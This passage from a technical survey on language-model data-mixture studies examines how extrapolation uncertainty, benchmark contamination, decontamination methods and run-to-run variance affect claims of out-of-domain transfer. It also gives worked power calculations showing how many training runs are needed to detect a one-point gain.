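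The line is too uncertain to support that conclusion. The prediction for TiKMiX-M has a standard error of 2.4 points, and its 95% interval extends 6.7 points either side. Most of the uncertainty comes from extrapolation, because the baselines' in-domain scores cover a range of only 0.74 points and TiKMiX-M is 2.4 points above the best of them. If the true slope were 0.75, which is less than one standard error from the fitted slope, TiKMiX-M would be exactly on the line, and with a smaller slope it would be above the line.

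The choice of in-domain test also matters, as Shi and colleagues found with images. The next table repeats the calculation for TiKMiX-M, predicting the same four out-of-domain benchmarks from different in-domain averages. The second row adds two more baselines, the mixtures that Wang and colleagues chose from training loss instead of influence.

| In-domain average | Baselines | Slope (standard error) | TiKMiX-M relative to the line | Standard error of prediction |
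|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 6 | 1.43 (0.87) | −1.8 | 2.4 |
| All five benchmarks | 8 | 1.07 (0.46) | −0.8 | 1.3 |
| ARC Easy and ARC Challenge | 6 | 0.37 (0.36) | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| MMLU, HellaSwag and TriviaQA | 6 | 0.21 (0.74) | +1.9 | 0.9 |

TiKMiX-M falls below, on or above the line depending on which of its own in-domain benchmarks are averaged. Leaving out ARC, where it gained most, lowers its expected score and makes it look robust. Even then, it is only about two standard errors above the line, which is not significant with so few baselines. We therefore can't tell from the table of scores whether the mixture improved or worsened transfer.

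More models would help, especially if their in-domain scores covered a wider range. The second row shows how much difference even two can make. Shi and colleagues got a wide range by training some of their models on only part of the data. Wang and colleagues could do something similar without new training by scoring checkpoints from earlier in each model's run. The results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that these checkpoints would form a separate curve for each mixture, at least until the mixture changes halfway through training. A reader could then compare the curves at the same in-domain score without extrapolating.

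## Audits of overlap and run-to-run variation

Comparing in-domain and out-of-domain scores assumes that the out-of-domain tests are new to the model and that a second training run on the same mixture would give almost the same scores. Researchers have tested both assumptions, and either can be wrong by enough to produce a gain of one or two points.

### Overlap in protein models

The best-controlled test of overlap uses protein language models, which predict the amino acids in a protein much as a text model predicts words. *Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models* (ICML 2026) compares models that had the same architecture, computation and later training for the task, and differed only in how much their pretraining data overlapped with the test data. The task was to detect and label protein domains, which are distinct units within a protein and are unrelated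 to the domains of a data mixture.

Overlap substantially increased the share of these units that the models found in the test proteins. Training loss, perplexity on validation proteins and performance on the same task on validation proteins hardly changed. The validation proteins had no detectable relatives in the other splits, so the models had improved only on proteins that resembled their pretraining data.

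A developer who watched only the loss and the validation scores would not have noticed the overlap, and the same could happen with text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu and models trained on C4 predict ordinary text equally well but have very different losses on MMLU's exam questions. Educational pages may be better training data, or they may just contain more text similar to the questions, and the loss on ordinary text can't show which explanation is right.

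Proteins allow a clean split because researchers can usually recognise related proteins from their sequences. Proteins with a common ancestor tend to have the same amino acids in corresponding positions. Search programs can compare every test protein with every training protein, so researchers can put each family entirely on one side of the split. The search may miss very distant relatives, but the criterion is at least explicit. Text has no equivalent criterion, since textbooks, recipes, forum posts and translations can all state that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain while having hardly any words in common.

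Even with proteins, an audit's result depends on what it compares. *LEMON-ZEST* (2026), a paper on a protein model, reports no exact copies of benchmark sequences among the model's 726,922 fine-tuning sequences. A similarity search found that about 10% of benchmark sequences were at least 70% identical to a fine-tuning sequence, and about 2.5% were at least 90% identical. The paper concludes that the benchmark scores reflect generalisation and not memorisation. But the audit covered only the fine-tuning data, not the roughly 90 million other sequences used in pretraining.

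A test set can also be free of detectable overlap with one model's training data but not with another's. In *Learning Topological Representations of Protein Structure and Dynamics* (2026), none of the 488 test proteins had a detectable relative in the paper's own training split. But when the researchers checked the training structures of ESM-IF1, an existing protein model, they found exact matches for 214 of the test proteins and nearly identical structures for another 47, together 53.5% of the test set. They could not check a second family of models, ESM2, because its developers never published the training sequences. Text researchers have the same problem when they compare a new mixture with a published model whose corpus is secret.

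Removing overlapping training data doesn't always change benchmark scores. *Greater than the Sum of Its Parts* (2025) removed every training protein that was more than 30% similar to a test protein over most of its length, and scores stayed about the same. However, it removed them only from the data for a later tuning stage, so the original pretraining data could still have contained relatives of the test proteins. Hermann, Fiedler and colleagues had already warned in *Beware of Data Leakage from Protein LLM Pretraining* (2024) that leakage from pretraining could make performance estimates unrealistic for proteins very unlike the pretraining data.

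### Overlap in images and text

Image-text models provide a similar test at the level of whole domains. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, is known for recognising objects in drawings and paintings as well as in photographs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tests whether this ability transfers from photographs or comes from drawings in CLIP's training data. The researchers sorted images from LAION, a set of captioned web images, into natural images and renditions such as drawings. They trained one CLIP model only on natural images and another on a random sample of the same size, an estimated 8% to 14% of which were renditions. The model trained only on natural images did much worse on renditions at every scale tested.

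They also replaced 13 or 16 million natural images with renditions while keeping the total fixed. This barely changed accuracy on natural images but greatly changed accuracy on renditions. Researchers who assumed that the training data was all photographs would have mistaken this for transfer from photographs. The mixture is a good choice for a developer who wants a model that is better at drawings, but the result is evidence only that training on drawings helps with drawings.

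Text researchers have not been able to divide their data so neatly. Kim and colleagues measure how close a corpus is to a benchmark by comparing word frequencies. If a word *w* makes up a share P(w) of the corpus and Q(w) of the benchmark, the unigram cross-entropy is

−Σ Q(w) · log P(w), summed over all words

One measure of how much a corpus differs from a benchmark is low when the corpus often uses the benchmark's words. A lower value predicted higher accuracy on every benchmark tested. Models can therefore benefit from a corpus that resembles the test even if it contains none of the questions.

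This measure would be easy to add to a mixture study. The word frequencies of a mixture are the weighted average of its domains' frequencies, P = w₁P₁ + … + wₙPₙ, so a researcher can calculate the cross-entropy for any mixture without training a model. If a new mixture is closer to the out-of-domain benchmarks than the baseline is, some of its gain probably comes from better coverage of their vocabulary. A gain on a benchmark that the new mixture is no closer to would be stronger evidence of transfer.

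The closest experiment to a controlled removal on text concerns fine-tuning on code. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) describes PriCoder, a method that teaches models to use unfamiliar software libraries by training them on synthetic problems. The researchers used an embedding model to find the synthetic problems most similar to the benchmark problems, then deleted them. As a control, they deleted the same amount of data at random, because a fall in scores could otherwise come from having less data. Both versions performed almost identically at every data size, so the gains did not depend on the problems closest to the tests. Pretraining researchers could use the same design by removing the web pages nearest to an out-of-domain benchmark, though they would have to train at least two more models.

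### Removing test questions

The usual defence against contamination is to search the corpus for word sequences from the test questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* uses a procedure developed for GPT-3, which looks for matching runs of 8 to 13 words. The procedure deletes each matching run and up to 200 characters on each side, splitting the document in two, and discards any document it has to split more than ten times. To avoid deleting common phrases, the Apple paper skips any run that appears more than 10,000 times in the corpus. Its own inspection suggested that the change from test questions to common phrases comes at about 300 occurrences, far below that cutoff.

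Suppose a test asks, "Which gas do plants take in from the air during photosynthesis?" A search for matching word sequences would find a web page that reproduces all 11 words. It could miss a page that says, "During photosynthesis, plants absorb carbon dioxide from the air," which gives away the answer but shares at most three consecutive words with the question. Lowering the minimum match to three words would delete every page containing "from the air". *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025), which uses matching word sequences to look for leaked test sentences, acknowledges that the method can miss sentences with small changes in form.

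This weakness matters more now that developers use language models to rewrite web pages for training. Rewritten text makes up about 30% of Nemotron-CC, and the best pages appear in five styles. A leaked question on one of those pages could survive in several versions. Because word matching can't detect rephrased text, the Apple team did not decontaminate the pool.

Models trained only on Nemotron-CC's rewritten text scored 55.4% on MMLU, against 28.8% for models trained only on its original web pages. Leaks may explain the gap, but the rewriting also favours the best pages and turns many of them into questions and answers. The Apple team found that decontamination made almost no difference on the other pool, but this does not rule out leaks because the check removed only word-for-word copies. Reassuringly, Core-targeted data had the same compute multiplier over unfiltered data on both pools.

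A search by meaning would find more rephrased questions, but it would also find ordinary teaching material. The sentence about carbon dioxide could be a rewritten test question or part of a biology lesson, and it helps the model equally either way. Before removing it, a researcher has to decide whether learning the fact from that page counts as cheating. In a test of transfer, even a lesson is a problem, because the claim is that the model learned the skill from other material.

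*The Pile* (2021) did not remove test questions from its training data because its developers could not anticipate every future benchmark, and it encouraged users to remove them for whichever tests they chose. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the CLIP paper, instead measured the overlap after training. Across 35 test datasets, the median share of examples with a duplicate in the training data was 2.2% and the largest was 21.5%. Nine datasets had no detected overlap.

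Comparing accuracy on the duplicated and clean parts of a dataset can mislead because the parts may differ in difficulty. On Kinetics-700, a set of video clips, accuracy appeared to be 20% lower on the duplicated part.

An overlap of 2.2% raises a model's score by 1.1 points, as much as many new mixtures gain, if the model gets every leaked question right and would otherwise have got half of them right. The leak affects a comparison between two mixtures only if one contains more of the leaked questions than the other. That could easily happen if the leaked questions are concentrated in one domain, such as a question-and-answer site, and the new mixture gives that domain more weight.

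### Variation between runs

Even with no overlap, two models trained on the same mixture will have different scores. One random seed sets the model's starting parameters and another sets the order of the training data, and changing either seed changes which questions the finished model gets right. Scores also vary between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during a single run.

Researchers often report only the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimates this at ±3.4 points for a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Repeating the same fine-tuning with different seeds gave roughly twice as much variation. The paper acknowledges that earlier comparisons between training recipes treated this variation as zero. Fine-tuning on a small dataset may vary more than pretraining does, so the factor of two may not apply elsewhere.

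The Apple team measured variation in pretraining by training ten models with different starting parameters and data orders. Each had 6.7 billion parameters and trained on 140 billion tokens selected for Core. The table shows the standard deviation of the scores, in percentage points. The last column gives the number of runs per mixture needed to detect a true gain of one point, calculated from the standard deviation as explained below.

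| Benchmark | Standard deviation | Runs per mixture |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.18 | 1 |
| SciQ | 0.32 | 2 |
| PIQA | 0.44 | 4 |
| LAMBADA | 0.48 | 4 |
| ARC Easy | 0.49 | 4 |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 12 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.85 | 12 |
| MMLU | 1.10 | 19 |
| WinoGrande | 1.15 | 21 |
| WebQuestions | 1.33 | 28 |
| Average of all ten | 0.24 | 1 |

The variation between runs on MMLU is surprising because the benchmark has 14,042 questions. If each answer varied independently between runs, the standard deviation of the score would be at most 0.42 points. The observed standard deviation is 1.10 points, so many answers must change together, and a longer test of the same kind would not remove the variation. The answers may change together because models of this size are only beginning to handle the letter format, and some runs learn it better than others.

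### Signal-to-noise ratio

Noise matters less on a benchmark where good and bad models have very different scores, so Heineman and colleagues compute a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and the noise is the standard deviation of the score over the last few checkpoints of one run, each divided by the average score. The ratio is the number of standard deviations between the best and worst models.

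Using checkpoints saves a lot of computation because it requires only one training run. To check whether checkpoints can substitute for repeated runs, Heineman and colleagues trained ten one-billion-parameter models with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with more variation between checkpoints also had more variation between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting parameters and 0.86 for data order. Checkpoints therefore show which benchmarks are noisy, but not exactly how far apart the scores of two runs will be.

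The next table gives the ratio for models of one billion parameters trained on 25 different corpora. These models are a good guide for mixture studies because the difference between them is their training data. The last two columns show how often a 60-million-parameter model correctly predicted which of two corpora would produce the better large model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The groups come from the TiKMiX paper.

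| Benchmark | Group | Ratio, accuracy | Ratio, bits-per-byte | Correct predictions, accuracy | Correct predictions, bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | in | 27.9 | 61.8 | 69% | 84% |
| ARC Easy | in | 21.0 | 64.6 | 94% | 92% |
| HellaSwag | in | 11.8 | 14.9 | 71% | 92% |
| MMLU | in | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| ARC Challenge | in | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83% | 95% |
| PIQA | out | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
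| OpenBookQA | out | 2.1 | 24.2 | 67% | 82% |

PIQA and OpenBookQA, both out-of-domain, have lower ratios for accuracy than all five in-domain benchmarks. If 25 equally good models had independent noise, chance alone would put the best and worst about 3.9 standard deviations apart, and the gaps on PIQA and OpenBookQA are about that size or smaller. The small models' predictions were better than chance, so the scores contain some information about the corpora. But on BoolQ, also out-of-domain, predictions from accuracy were right only 50% of the time. On such tests, a mixture that helped both groups equally would show a clear gain in-domain and an uncertain one out-of-domain.

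The ratio changes with model size. In a second set of measurements, Heineman and colleagues compared openly available models with the Olmo team's models at four scales. The ratio for SocialIQA fell from 8.7 at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.0 at 32 billion, as the larger models' scores moved closer together. For a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.9 at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.5 at 7 billion. OpenBookQA and BoolQ had the lowest ratios of the 18 knowledge benchmarks at the smallest scale.

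Heineman and colleagues found that adding questions beyond about 1,000 brought diminishing returns on some benchmarks. A random sample of 1,000 ARC Easy questions was better for choosing between corpora than all of MMLU, and 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects were better than all 57. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints, which requires extra evaluation but no extra training, also made predictions from small models more reliable, raising the share of correct choices on a 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%.

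### Detecting a one-point gain

Suppose a new mixture raises average accuracy on ARC Challenge by one point, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.85 points, as in the Apple results. With one run per mixture, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.85 × √2, or about 1.2 points. Two equally good mixtures would then differ by a point or more in about 40% of comparisons, so a one-point lead from one pair of runs is weak evidence that the new mixture is better.

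With *k* runs of each mixture, the standard error of the difference between the averages is σ√(2/k), where σ is the standard deviation between runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of δ at the usual 5% significance level, the gain must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

k = 15.7 · σ² / δ²

ARC Challenge would need 12 runs of each mixture, or 24 in total. This figure is rough because the standard deviation was estimated from only ten runs. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.58 to 1.55 points, which would require between 6 and 38 runs of each mixture. This is practical for small proxy models, but few developers would train a seven-billion-parameter model 24 times to confirm a one-point difference.

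With extra runs, a researcher can tell whether one mixture is better on these 1,172 questions, but telling whether it is better at school science in general also requires enough questions. If two models get different results on a share *d* of *n* questions, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about √(d/n). If *d* is one fifth, the standard error on ARC Challenge is 1.3 points. Detecting a one-point gain with the same 80% chance would then take 7.85 × 0.2 / 0.01², or about 15,700 questions, which is 13 times the size of ARC Challenge and 31 times that of OpenBookQA.

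Averaging over several benchmarks reduces the noise if it is independent between them. The Apple data supports this assumption for differences between runs, since the ten-benchmark average had a standard deviation of 0.24 points and independent noise would give 0.26. The average of four benchmarks, each with a standard deviation of 0.85 points, would have a standard deviation of about 0.43 points, so three runs per mixture would be enough to detect a one-point gain in the average.

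Averaging benchmarks helps only if the mixture improves the whole group. If it raises one of the four benchmarks by a point and leaves the others unchanged, the average rises by 0.25 points. Detecting that would take about 46 runs per mixture, compared with 12 for that benchmark alone. Averaging can also hide real differences when models have different strengths. At 1.5 billion parameters, the average of nine standard benchmarks had a signal-to-noise ratio of 19.1, compared with 39.8 for HellaSwag alone. The noise was about the same, but the models' average scores were closer together than their HellaSwag scores.

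The choice of benchmarks to average therefore matters as much as their number. *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026) describes how the Olmo 3 team grouped its benchmarks into clusters and tracked the average of each. The clusters turned out to depend on format, as benchmarks with written answers moved to a different cluster when the team converted them into multiple-choice questions. An out-of-domain group chosen by subject may therefore combine benchmarks that respond to training in different ways.

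The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much of the TiKMiX gains could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues trained one model per mixture, and a standard deviation of one point on each benchmark is a reasonable guess for models of one billion parameters. The standard error of the difference between two mixtures would then be 0.63 points averaged over the five in-domain benchmarks and 0.71 points averaged over the four out-of-domain ones. TiKMiX-M's lead over RegMix is 3.8 standard errors in-domain and 2.0 out-of-domain. The in-domain gain is very unlikely to be luck. The out-of-domain gain is probably real but borderline, and a few more runs of each mixture would settle the question.
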